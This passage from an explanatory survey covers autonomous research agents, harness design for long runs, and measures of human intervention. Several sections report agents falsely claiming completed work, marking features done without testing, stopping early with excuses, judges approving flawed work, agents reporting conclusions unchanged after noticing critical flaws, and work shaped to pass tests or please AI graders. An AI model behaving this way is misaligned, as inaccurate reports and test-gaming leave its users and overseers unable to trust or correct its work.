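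*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), finds that the clearest successes generally come from systems that use an automatic check to determine whether a result counts. Without such a check, outsiders often can't tell how good the work is. Of 24 systems in the survey, 83% have public code, but only 38% have public random seeds or logs, which are needed to reproduce a run.

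### Are these failures temporary?

The best reason to expect these failures to become less common is how quickly the newest models have improved. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 4.8 met 60% of the scientists' requirements and Opus 5.5 met 80%. Nine of Opus 4.8's 15 submissions contained false claims of completed work, compared with one of GPT-6 Astra's. None of GPT-6 Astra's papers contradicted its code or its recorded numbers. Fei and colleagues argued in August that stronger models would probably keep making unsupported claims. These later results count against that prediction, although GPT-6 Astra was also the judge.

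Some of the remaining failures look fixable without a better model. Harness developers could block a report until the agent fixes any flaw it has identified or withdraws the affected claim. Agents may also lose instructions less often, because OpenAI now lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search its earlier work in Codex, which makes it less dependent on repeated summaries. In the shadow evaluations, the AI referee recognised many of the main problems, so developers might also use such reviews to train agents to write better papers.

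The opposing case starts from the fact that an agent's log contains only the ideas it had. A harness can force an agent to deal with a flaw it has written down, but Fei and colleagues point out that it can't compare the chosen hypothesis with one the agent never considered. Training may not easily fix this, because a developer who rewards agents for pleasing an AI reviewer may get more persuasive papers instead of better research. And when Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness after their pilot runs, it made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the agents it was meant to fix had done. *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026) argues that people should remain responsible for deciding which ideas deserve sustained work, and its system is designed to leave that choice to them.

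*Into the Unknown* gives each side some support. Honest reporting improved sharply, but Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra all missed at least one scientific target on 9 of the 15 problems. That count may hide progress, because a submission that narrowly misses one target counts the same as one that misses them all. But so far, the evidence that newer agents describe their research accurately is much stronger than the evidence that they know what to do when it isn't working.

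## Can agents judge their own work when nothing outside checks it?

An agent with no score and no expert to ask can review its own work or have another copy of the model review it. This helps only to the extent that the reviewer's errors differ from the author's. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 80% of bad drafts, but half of the bad drafts have a flaw in a blind spot it shares with the author. It then catches 80% of the other half, or 40% overall. Even a hundred copies of that reviewer would catch at most half of the bad drafts, because they all miss the shared flaws. Two reviewers that each catch 40% but make their mistakes independently would together catch 64%.

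A second copy of the model has the same training as the first, so if the bus ridership agent wrongly assumes that fares explain most changes in ridership, its reviewer probably does too. The reviewer may also have the same evidence, and if it sees only the draft and the merged table, it can't tell that a bus line went missing when the agent merged the files. But it can notice that two totals disagree, especially if it starts with a fresh context and hasn't read the reasoning that led to them. Checking can also be much easier than doing the work, as it is with a sudoku.

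### Fixing wrong answers and spoiling right ones

A review can also make good work worse. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and g the share of right answers that it spoils. The review changes accuracy by

(1 − a)f − ag

If a model is right 80% of the time, and reviewing its work fixes a fifth of its wrong answers but spoils one in twenty of its right ones, its accuracy stays at 80%. The more accurate the model already is, the more a small rate of spoiling matters. An experiment can easily hide this by stopping the revisions as soon as the answer matches the answer key, because the model then never revises a right answer.

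Researchers found in 2023 that language models did not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside information. Chen and colleagues count this among the most consequential findings in their survey, because it showed that a popular method did not do what people assumed. Ding and colleagues describe a similar problem in ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from the same period, whose developers reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

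Reasoning models now correct some of their own work before anyone sees a draft, often rechecking a step and changing course as they work towards an answer. This works well in mathematics, but developers train these models largely on problems with checkable answers, and self-correction, like other skills learned that way, may not carry over to work without such answers. Fei and colleagues also found that an agent that notices a critical flaw in its own work often reports the conclusion unchanged.

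### When the reviewer reads the same evidence

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes how a shared mistake can pass through review. The AI Scientist, an early research system from the company Sakana, was asked to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. Its new training schedule raised accuracy but also used more computation. The system's finished paper still presented this as more efficient training, with accuracy as the main evidence.

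If a paper measures accuracy but accuracy doesn't match the original goal, a reviewer agent that only checks whether the results follow from the methods will find nothing wrong. It would have to compare the measure with the goal to catch the error. Two agents debating the paper would also miss the error if both had accepted accuracy as the measure. Rasheed and colleagues propose that agents link each important claim to the specific evidence for and against it, so that a reader can check the claim without retracing the whole project.

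Few systems have a better check built in. Ding and colleagues' survey includes nine systems that run a research loop without a person. Seven of them check their work only by rerunning steps mechanically, and an eighth relies on its developers' claims. The ninth has an externally validated measurement inside its loop, but it predates language-model agents.

A harness can at least reject claims that come without evidence. In a 2025 experiment called EviBound, an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, and verification confirmed none of them. When the harness required evidence for each claim, the false claims no longer got through. Eight tasks are too few to estimate how often agents make such claims, but requiring evidence takes little effort. If a harness required the ridership agent to supply the table behind every percentage, it would expose an invented figure, but it would not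 reveal that the table leaves out a bus line.

### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

Choosing between research plans before anyone has carried them out means judging without feedback. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this for AI safety research. A model read two proposals and predicted which one an experienced researcher had preferred. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs, and the worst was right on about 41%. The estimate for people is 77%.

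Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, researchers who had not taken part in a discussion agreed with the strongly confident preferences that came out of it 68% of the time. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two proposals' scores were at least two points apart.

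The 77% figure therefore measures agreement on cases that an expert found clear after discussing them, whereas the models judged them without discussion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the experts may sometimes have made the better choice. In recordings of the discussions, about a third of the experts' disagreements arose because someone misread a proposal, found it confusing or didn't know about earlier work. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work, or from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Closer reading would resolve many disagreements of the first kind but few of the second.

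With only 92 pairs, luck has a large effect. A model guessing at random would score between roughly 40% and 60% in 95 tests out of 100. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average, the same as Fable 5. The pairs also share proposals, which makes the scores even noisier. Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning is somewhat better evidence of skill. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it rated one proposal at a time. But both comparisons used the same small set of pairs, and no other model improved in both.

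Sarah Wang reran the TASTE test in November 2026 with newer models. Two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. A score somewhat below chance can easily be luck on a test this small, so the rerun doesn't show that models' judgement is getting worse. But it also shows none of the rapid progress that models made on scored tasks over the same period. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is his opinion of the model in general use, not an explanation of its TASTE score. If he is right, a review by a similar model would be a poor safeguard, because both models would favour the same things.

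Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question it was written for, although they, like the experts, had been instructed not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points. Fable 5 did better on the other 74 pairs, getting 69% right. An agent reviewing its own report could make the same mistake by checking whether the report answers the request but not whether the answer is worth having.

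### Judgement when results come back

Models judge research much better when they can see the results of experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model being tested designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the model designed the next one. This continued for up to 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful graphics processor, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

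Sherburn measures a model's judgement by how little computing it needs to match an expert's score. A model that needs half as much as the expert has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of an average human attempt. The comparison is demanding because it uses the best human attempt at each problem, though some problems had only two attempts. Leading models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but improvement in their final scores has not accelerated in the same way. Newer models seem mainly to reach a given result with fewer experiments.

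TASTE and TasteVal differ in more than feedback. TasteVal fixes the problem and scores the outcome, whereas the experts in TASTE were partly judging which problems were worth working on. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) also found that models are weaker at choosing questions than at designing studies. In its test, based on the work of a leading political scientist, the newest models designed better studies than his published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

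*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals written by six models, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches and expected success. Under this measure, a good idea that nobody pursued counts against the model.

### Separating the maker from the judge

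In Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development*, published in March 2026, an engineer reports that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was obviously mediocre, especially in design, where no test can settle whether the work is good. To improve on self-review, the engineer gave the judging to a separate agent. A separate judge is still a language model and tends to be generous to other models' work, but the engineer found it far easier to make that judge sceptical than to make the agent doing the work critical of itself.

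For web pages, the engineer replaced the question of whether a design is beautiful with four written criteria:

- the design forms a coherent whole with its own identity
- it shows deliberate choices instead of templates and typical AI patterns, such as purple gradients over white cards
- the spacing, colours and typography are technically sound
- people can find their way around and complete tasks

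The first two counted for more because Claude already did well on the last two. The engineer also gave the judge examples with detailed scores so that its scores would better match the engineer's taste. The judge opened each page in a browser, scored it and wrote a critique. The maker then improved the design or started again. A run took 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours. In the tenth round of one run, the maker discarded a polished but conventional museum website and built a three-dimensional gallery with doorways between the rooms.

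Scores generally rose over the rounds before levelling off, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. Even the first versions, made before the judge had given any feedback, were noticeably better than pages made without criteria, so part of the gain came from giving the maker the criteria as instructions.

For whole applications, the engineer added a planner that expanded a short request into a full specification. Before each stage of work, the maker and judge agreed in writing what would count as "done". The test was to build a program for making simple video games. A single agent produced one in which the game did not respond to the controls. The three agents produced a playable game, although one level had a wall too high to jump over. Nextpoint's *Article Review* gives the costs as $9 for the single agent and $200 for the three.

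This is one comparison, and the engineer knew which system had made which program. The planner had also expanded the project to 16 features, so we can't tell from the result how much the judge contributed. For $200, a user could have run the single agent about 22 times, though someone would then have had to find the best version.

The judge also had help that plain self-review lacks. It clicked through the running program, so it could find faults that the maker's account of the work didn't show. The engineer also had to correct its judgement, because in early runs it found real problems and then talked itself into approving the work anyway. It took several rounds of checking its logs for decisions that seemed wrong and rewriting its instructions before the grading was reasonable.

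The judge was less necessary with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It became an unnecessary expense on tasks that the maker could already do reliably, but it was still useful on harder ones. In a four-hour run that cost $124, the judge reported that a music program's record button captured no sound and that users could not drag clips along the timeline.

But Claude can't hear, so the judge was less useful for deciding whether the music was good. Written criteria also have gaps. The game program never made clear that users should create characters before building a level, so the engineer had to work this out by trial and error. The wording of the criteria can also have side effects, as when the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" pushed the designs towards a similar look.

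A judge could help the ridership agent in the same way by recalculating the figures from the original files, where it might find the missing bus line. A criterion could also require the report to consider the most plausible causes, but the judge can enforce this only if it can identify those causes.

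## How are agents kept on track without a person watching?

A run of several days fills the context window many times and may outlast the computer session it started in. Each time the window fills or the session ends, the agent has to continue from what the harness has saved. The harness's developers therefore have to decide in advance what the agent writes down, when it starts afresh and what makes it stop.

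In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described how hard it was to get agents to make steady progress across many context windows. A summary of the guide lists three failures. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code and no notes. Later sessions saw the existing work and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without checking that they worked end to end. In Anthropic's harness, a first agent split the specification into a list of tasks, and a coding agent built one feature at a time and left notes for the next session.

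Most harnesses for long runs now combine several such parts, and each can cause a failure as well as prevent one:

| Part | Failure it addresses | Failure it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | The agent attempts everything at once, or too little | A mistake in the plan spreads to all later work |
| Progress file | A new session repeats old dead ends | A false entry misleads every later session |
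| Small units with saved states | One bad edit ruins hours of work | Pieces that work separately but not together |
| Compaction | The context window fills up | The summary drops a rule or a warning |
| Fresh session | The agent loses the thread or wraps up early | The new session lacks anything nobody wrote down |
| Restart loop | The agent stops before it has finished | Endless changes to finished work |
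| Helper agents | One agent can only do one thing at a time | Agents duplicate or overwrite each other's work |
| Time and money budget | Costs grow without limit | The run ends just before it would have succeeded |
| Stopping rule | The agent persists with a hopeless experiment | A noisy result ends a good one |

### A cosmology program written over several days

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a job that used most of these parts. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted a program that predicts the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. An established program, CLASS, already does this, but the new one also had to calculate how its predictions change when the inputs change, which makes fitting cosmological theories to data much faster. The target was to agree with CLASS to within 0.1%, about as closely as CLASS agrees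 with the other standard program.

Mishra-Sharma first worked on the plan with Claude until it looked sound. The plan went into a file that the harness always keeps in the agent's context and that the agent can edit. A second file served as lab notes. Mishra-Sharma recommends that such notes list finished tasks, accuracy at key points, known limitations, and failed approaches with the reason each one failed. The bus ridership agent could note, for example, that it ruled out fares because ridership fell just as much on the free routes.

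Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on a shared computing cluster. Its instructions for such a job are to run the tests before saving a version, save after every meaningful piece of work, and never save a version that fails a test that earlier versions passed. If the session ends, a new one can start with a single instruction to read the notes and take the next task. The new session has the plan, the notes and the last working version, but none of the earlier conversation.

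After a few days, the program agreed with CLASS to within 1% across its outputs. It did not reach acceptable accuracy in every regime, and Mishra-Sharma does not consider it ready for production use. The agent sometimes spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once. For a while, it also tested the program with only one set of cosmological parameters, although CLASS could have supplied the right answers for many others. The harness made the agent run its tests but could not detect that they were too narrow.

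Mishra-Sharma is only generally familiar with this field, and specialists have typically needed months or years to write programs with some of the same features. Mishra-Sharma did check the saved versions from time to time, sometimes on a phone, so the run wasn't completely unwatched.

### Starting again

Unlike compaction, a fresh session starts a new agent with only a handover document. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work as it approached what it took to be its context limit, which Anthropic's engineers called "context anxiety". Compaction alone didn't stop this, but fresh sessions did. They added delay and cost, and the handover had to contain everything the next agent needed. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer showed the behaviour, which made fresh sessions unnecessary in that harness. *Scaling Managed Agents* calls them "dead weight".

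Agents also stop early for other reasons. Mishra-Sharma describes models that make an excuse to leave a large task unfinished, such as that it is getting late. A common remedy is the "Ralph" loop, which restarts the agent with the same instruction. In one version, every restart opens a fresh session that reads the plan and notes from disk. In another, the harness waits until the agent says it has finished, then sends a prompt asking whether it really has. Mishra-Sharma's example allows up to 20 rounds and ends sooner if the agent writes "DONE". Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a file of tasks.

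A loop that relies on the agent to say when it has finished can still end too soon. If the agent wrongly says it has finished in 10% of checks, and the job needs ten more rounds, it will get through all ten only 35% of the time. Asking the agent again whether it has finished also adds no information by itself. In *Into the Unknown*, for example, Claude Fable 5 kept relying on its faulty completion checker. The cosmology agent had a better basis for its answer, because it could compare its program with CLASS again.

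### A compiler by 16 agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a much larger project. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler from scratch, without internet access. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. Each time an agent's session ended, a script started a new one with the same prompt. The script had no stopping rule, but one agent accidentally ended its own loop by shutting down the program running the script.

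No agent was in charge. To claim a task, an agent put a small text file in a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control system forced the second to choose another. Each agent worked on its own copy of the project, merged its changes with everyone else's and then deleted the text file. Because every session began without memory, agents were prompted to keep detailed progress files. Carlini also gave some agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or improving the documentation.

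The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, or about $10 per session. The result was a compiler of 100,000 lines that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites. It also had several known defects:

- it relied on GCC, a long-established free compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that stage took up more than 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32
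- its assembler and linker, which finish the translation, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's in the demonstration
- the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from GCC with every optimisation turned off
- it could not build every project, so it was not a replacement for an ordinary compiler

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded. New features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked, even after Carlini added automatic checks to stop this.

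### How much the compiler owed to tests

Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' surroundings, and warned that if the verifier isn't nearly perfect, the agents will solve the wrong problem. Much of the test material already existed, including high-quality test suites and open-source programs to compile. Nobody reviewed each step, but Carlini watched for mistakes during the project and wrote new tests to catch them.

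The tests also had to suit a language model. Long output would have filled the context window, so the test program printed a few lines and wrote the rest to a log that agents could search. Agents can't tell how much time has passed and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a quick option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could notice when something broke. Samples differed between agents, so together they still covered all the tests.

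Dividing the work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler only a random selection. If the kernel then failed, the problem was in that selection, and the agent could narrow it down by giving some of those files back to GCC. This let each agent look for a different bug.

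This only works if a correct compiler already exists. An agent researching why a city's ridership is falling has no correct explanation to swap in piece by piece. The compiler is therefore good evidence that agents can work for two weeks towards a well-tested target, but weak evidence that they can do two weeks of research.

The tests also seem to have shaped the compiler's design. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM. Lattner was generally impressed and compared the code to a competent textbook implementation, but several design choices suggested to him that the agents had aimed to pass tests rather than build the general structures a human would.

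### Keeping a larger team together

Anthropic's agents needed a better record of who was doing what to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively, according to Anthropic. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on and shows which are ready to prove. The agents finished in 11 days, in August 2026. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, according to Anthropic's technical report.

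*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day project whose record included rules for stopping. The agent had to reproduce a published finding that a model's training collapses when it learns from examples that are too out of date, and that a certain correction prevents this. A supervising session woke at intervals, read a short file on the project's state, acted and updated the file. The harness prevented the session from stopping before it had done so. The session woke 211 times and had its context reset 47 times.

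Before each experiment, the agent wrote down what would count as success, when to stop early and how much computing it could use. A reviewer that had not seen the conversation then checked the plan. In 30 reviews, the reviewer found seven critical problems. One was a stopping rule that would have compared a method with its rival during a temporary dip in the rival's performance. The agent would have followed the rule and recorded the wrong verdict in the progress file.

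Written rules did not always keep agents on track. In Nijkamp and colleagues' system, an agent watching a training job once ended its session before the job finished, which left expensive processors idle. The system added a warning to every later set of instructions, but the same thing happened again. The harness then blocked agents from ending a session while their job was still running, and the problem did not recur.

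The agent reproduced the finding using 2,215 of the 3,000 GPU hours it was allowed. A person checked in once a day, and the agent escalated 25 questions. But this was one project with a known answer, and nobody ran it without the harness for comparison.

Other developers use simpler arrangements. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026), a small computer starts Claude Code five times a day to work on eight software projects. The agent sorts bug reports, repairs failing tests and builds features Holloran requested the night before. Holloran reviews the changes before merging them, so errors that the tests miss get human review within a day or so instead of accumulating for weeks.

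### Surviving a crash, and still being wrong

An agent that keeps a factory stocked may wait three weeks for a delivery, and its computer may restart in the meantime. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* explains how the agent can then resume its work. The system running the agent records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program runs again from the beginning, but it takes the results of completed steps from the record instead of repeating them. If the agent has already collected quotes and received the manager's approval, it reads both from the record and goes back to waiting for the goods.

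Anthropic's Managed Agents service uses its separately stored log in a similar way. If the harness crashes, a new one loads the log and continues from the last event. If the separate computer where the agent runs commands fails, the model receives an ordinary error message and can request a replacement.

Saving progress regularly greatly reduces the time long jobs lose to crashes. Suppose a job needs 20 hours of work and has a 5% chance of crashing in each hour. It takes about 36 hours on average if every crash sends it back to the start, but about 21 hours if it saves its progress every hour.

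However, the record can be incomplete. If the agent places an order and crashes before recording it, the restarted program may order the same parts again. A developer can prevent this by giving each order a unique number, so that the supplier's system recognises the duplicate. The record can also be out of date. If the supplier has raised the price since the manager approved it, the agent should ask again before paying.

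Durable execution also preserves mistakes. If the ridership agent drops a bus line at step 30, every restart restores the incomplete data. Unlike a crash, the missing line gives the harness no sign that something has gone wrong.

### How much comes from the model?

Chen and colleagues report in their survey that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete. But they also name separating the harness's contribution from the model's as one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems.

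There may be no single answer, because the value of a harness depends on the model. In an invented example, a weak model succeeds on 20% of tasks in a plain harness and 50% in an elaborate one, while a strong model succeeds on 60% and 65%. The elaborate harness adds 30 percentage points for the weak model but only 5 for the strong one.

Controlled comparisons disagree about how much the harness matters. In *Beyond Final Scores*, seven models had quite different mean scores in one shared harness. Li and colleagues then ran GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code in their developers' own harnesses. Both became more consistent from run to run, but their best scores and the ranking of the models hardly changed. On these tasks, which have a reliable score, the model mattered more than the choice among good harnesses.

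*The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) cites a test in which the same model completed between 17 and 22 of 25 tasks (68% to 88%), depending on which of eight harnesses it used. If all eight harnesses were equally good and every result were independent, luck alone would typically put the best and worst about 24 percentage points apart. Luck produces a smaller gap when all the harnesses attempt the same tasks, but it could still explain much of the difference. Zaninotto, who examined 246 public code repositories and 57 publications, considers this test about the only proper measurement in the field.

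*Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) adds structure by running existing coding agents in repeated rounds of planning, coding and testing. After three rounds, scores were on average 52% higher, in relative terms, than those of the same agents without the added structure. Some of that gain may come from the extra work rather than from how it is organised. In another trial, of more than 70 rounds over several days, the system built a playable shooting game.

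*StateHarness* (Zhang, 2026) has the agent record its current problem, findings and unfinished work, and searches for other files that a change might affect. With it, agents fully completed 35% of multi-step restructuring tasks, up from 29%. On another benchmark, they fixed 39.5% of bugs, up from 35.1%, but also broke more tests that had previously passed.

Newer models can sometimes work with less support. When Carlini tried the compiler project on earlier models, Opus 4.5 was the first to write a compiler that could pass large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any large real project. Opus 4.6's compiler later did. In November, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, repeated the Fermat proof without Prove2Me. A thousand agents coordinated through a shared database and ordinary version control, and one of them assigned work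 to the rest. They took 28.7 hours and used a third as much output text as the first team.

Martin and colleagues gave the agents 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas already proved in the first project, while the first team had to work out much of the route for itself. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Prove2Me was unnecessary, or that the newer model caused the whole improvement.

### When more structure makes things worse

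Adding agents can make performance worse even when the total budget stays the same. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compared 180 configurations on four benchmarks, with five ways of organising agents. More agents helped on tasks that could be divided up, but could severely reduce performance on tasks where each step depended on the one before. The cosmology program has dependent steps, and a small error in one stage shifts everything after it, so Mishra-Sharma preferred a single main agent. Research on bus ridership can be partly divided up, since several agents could read reports at once, but somebody still has to weigh all the explanations together.

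Other structure adds cost without improving results. In *Unhobbling agent harnesses*, Martin (2026) tested two additions on a toy benchmark of 44 customer-support requests. An instruction to look up each order again after a refund or escalation raised the cost by 23%, and a second model that reviewed every tool call raised it by 89%. Neither improved the results. Anthropic also removed more than 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code for its newer models, with no measurable loss on coding tests.

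It isn't always obvious which parts of a harness to remove. Anthropic's engineer first cut many parts at once from the application-building harness described in the last section. The results got worse, and the engineer couldn't tell which part had mattered. Removing one part at a time showed that, with Opus 4.6, the work no longer had to be divided into short stages, but the agent still built less ambitious applications without the planner.

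These tests can show that a part is unnecessary only for preventing the failures they measure. A rule that protects a user's files, or makes an agent look for a missing bus line, may hardly affect a coding score. If a developer removes such a rule and no test covers it, they may not learn that it was needed until someone finds the mistake.

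## How much do people still steer agents in real work?

In most of the long runs described so far, someone checked in from time to time, even if only on a phone. In 2026, several AI companies published figures on how often people do this in ordinary work. At OpenAI, agents finish fewer than half of the longer research tasks without help, though that share has about doubled since March. These figures also depend on which tasks people give agents and how closely they like to watch, so they don't directly measure how much help agents need.

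### What OpenAI recorded

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) covers the use of coding agents across the company's research organisation. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. METR's time horizon also measures task length by how long a person would need.

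OpenAI published a follow-up, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how many tasks agents completed with no intervention at all:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate varied even more by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, it was 79% for watching training runs for problems, but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and delivers their answers. Poor feedback doesn't obviously explain the gap, because programmers can test code. The code for running models may be harder to write, or researchers may step in sooner when a mistake could reach customers.

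Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents fail 75% of the complex inference coding tasks, a figure that includes any task that succeeded after a person helped. For example, if agents completed 25 of 100 tasks unaided and 45 after a hint, and failed the other 30, the reported rate would be 75%, but the actual failure rate would be 30%.

The share of tasks with "at least one" intervention is also a poor measure of how much people steered, since one hint counts the same as twenty corrections. Longer tasks give people more chances to step in. If each hour of human-equivalent work had a 12% chance of an intervention, 12% of one-hour tasks and 54% of six-hour tasks would have at least one, even though people steered both equally closely.

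When OpenAI interviewed its researchers about the quality of the agents' work, they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviews covered, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Despite these criticisms, the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

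### Who decides what to work on?

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up very little of the text, but this is weak evidence that people do the planning, because plans are short. An agent could write one sentence to drop an experiment but thousands of lines of code to run it. More informatively, OpenAI says directly that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

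Agents now do more of the troubleshooting. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. A broken experiment often produces an error message, and the agent can rerun it to check a repair, but the agent gets no such feedback when it chooses the wrong experiment.

Scientists elsewhere do sometimes ask AI for research directions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. Scientists exploring directions often asked it to propose what to investigate, but when developing a specific question they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or criticise it. They followed up after about a third of requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. The researchers all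 have ties to OpenAI. They studied requests to a chatbot, so the follow-up rate may be different for agents working alone for hours.

### How sessions become a success rate

For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI system, which it called an "agentic classifier", to judge whether each task had succeeded. It then left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

Leaving out uncertain sessions can change the reported success rate a lot. Suppose that of 100 sessions, 40 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain. The reported rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

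The uncertain sessions are unlikely to be a random sample. If an agent speeds up a program, a classifier can read the timings. But the main explanation in the bus ridership agent's report may be right or wrong, so the classifier would often have to call the outcome uncertain. The published rates therefore probably describe work with clear results better than they describe open-ended work, where other evidence suggests that agents do worse.

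OpenAI used an updated method in November, so the November figures aren't directly comparable with September's. Both reports cover only the tasks researchers chose to give to agents.

### A higher rate from the same agent

Suppose an agent finishes 80% of monitoring tasks and 10% of coding tasks without help, and never improves. The researchers using it gradually learn what it is good at and give it more monitoring:

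| Month | Monitoring tasks finished | Coding tasks finished | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 24% |
| October | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45% |

The overall rate nearly doubles, much as OpenAI's did for tasks of two to four hours. If every task in the example took a person three hours, grouping tasks by length wouldn't show why the rate rose.

The choice of tasks can also hide progress. If the agent improved to 90% on monitoring and 20% on coding, but researchers now used it for coding 95% of the time, its overall rate would still be about 24%.

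OpenAI cautioned that changes in delegation may have affected its figures. Its September report contains evidence that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the rate, and using agents much more to monitor training runs, which would tend to raise it. Use was also growing very fast, as Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which values the usage at OpenAI's public prices. The agents very probably improved over those months, since their scores on fixed tests rose too, but the doubling from 23% to 46% doesn't show by how much.

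Comparing success rates for each kind of task in March and October would be more informative. In the invented example, they would be 80% for one kind and 10% for the other in both months. EconoTimes's breakdown covers only one period, so it can't show whether the rates changed.

### Three companies, three measures

Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI nevertheless wrote most of DeepMind's production code. Across Google, AI generates 75% of new code and developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*.

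These figures are compatible, because one sentence from a person can direct an agent to write a thousand lines of code. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) describes an extreme case from a talk. OpenAI's engineers built ChatGPT's advertising product with Codex agents and wrote none of the code by hand, but they used several layers of testing and reviewed the proposed changes in batches. The speaker described engineers as managers of agents.

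Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

| Company | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated tasks of two to four hours that agents finish unaided | 46% |
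| Google DeepMind | Code changes that need a person to steer or contribute | About 88% |
| Anthropic | All AI research and development work that Claude leads under supervision | 26% |

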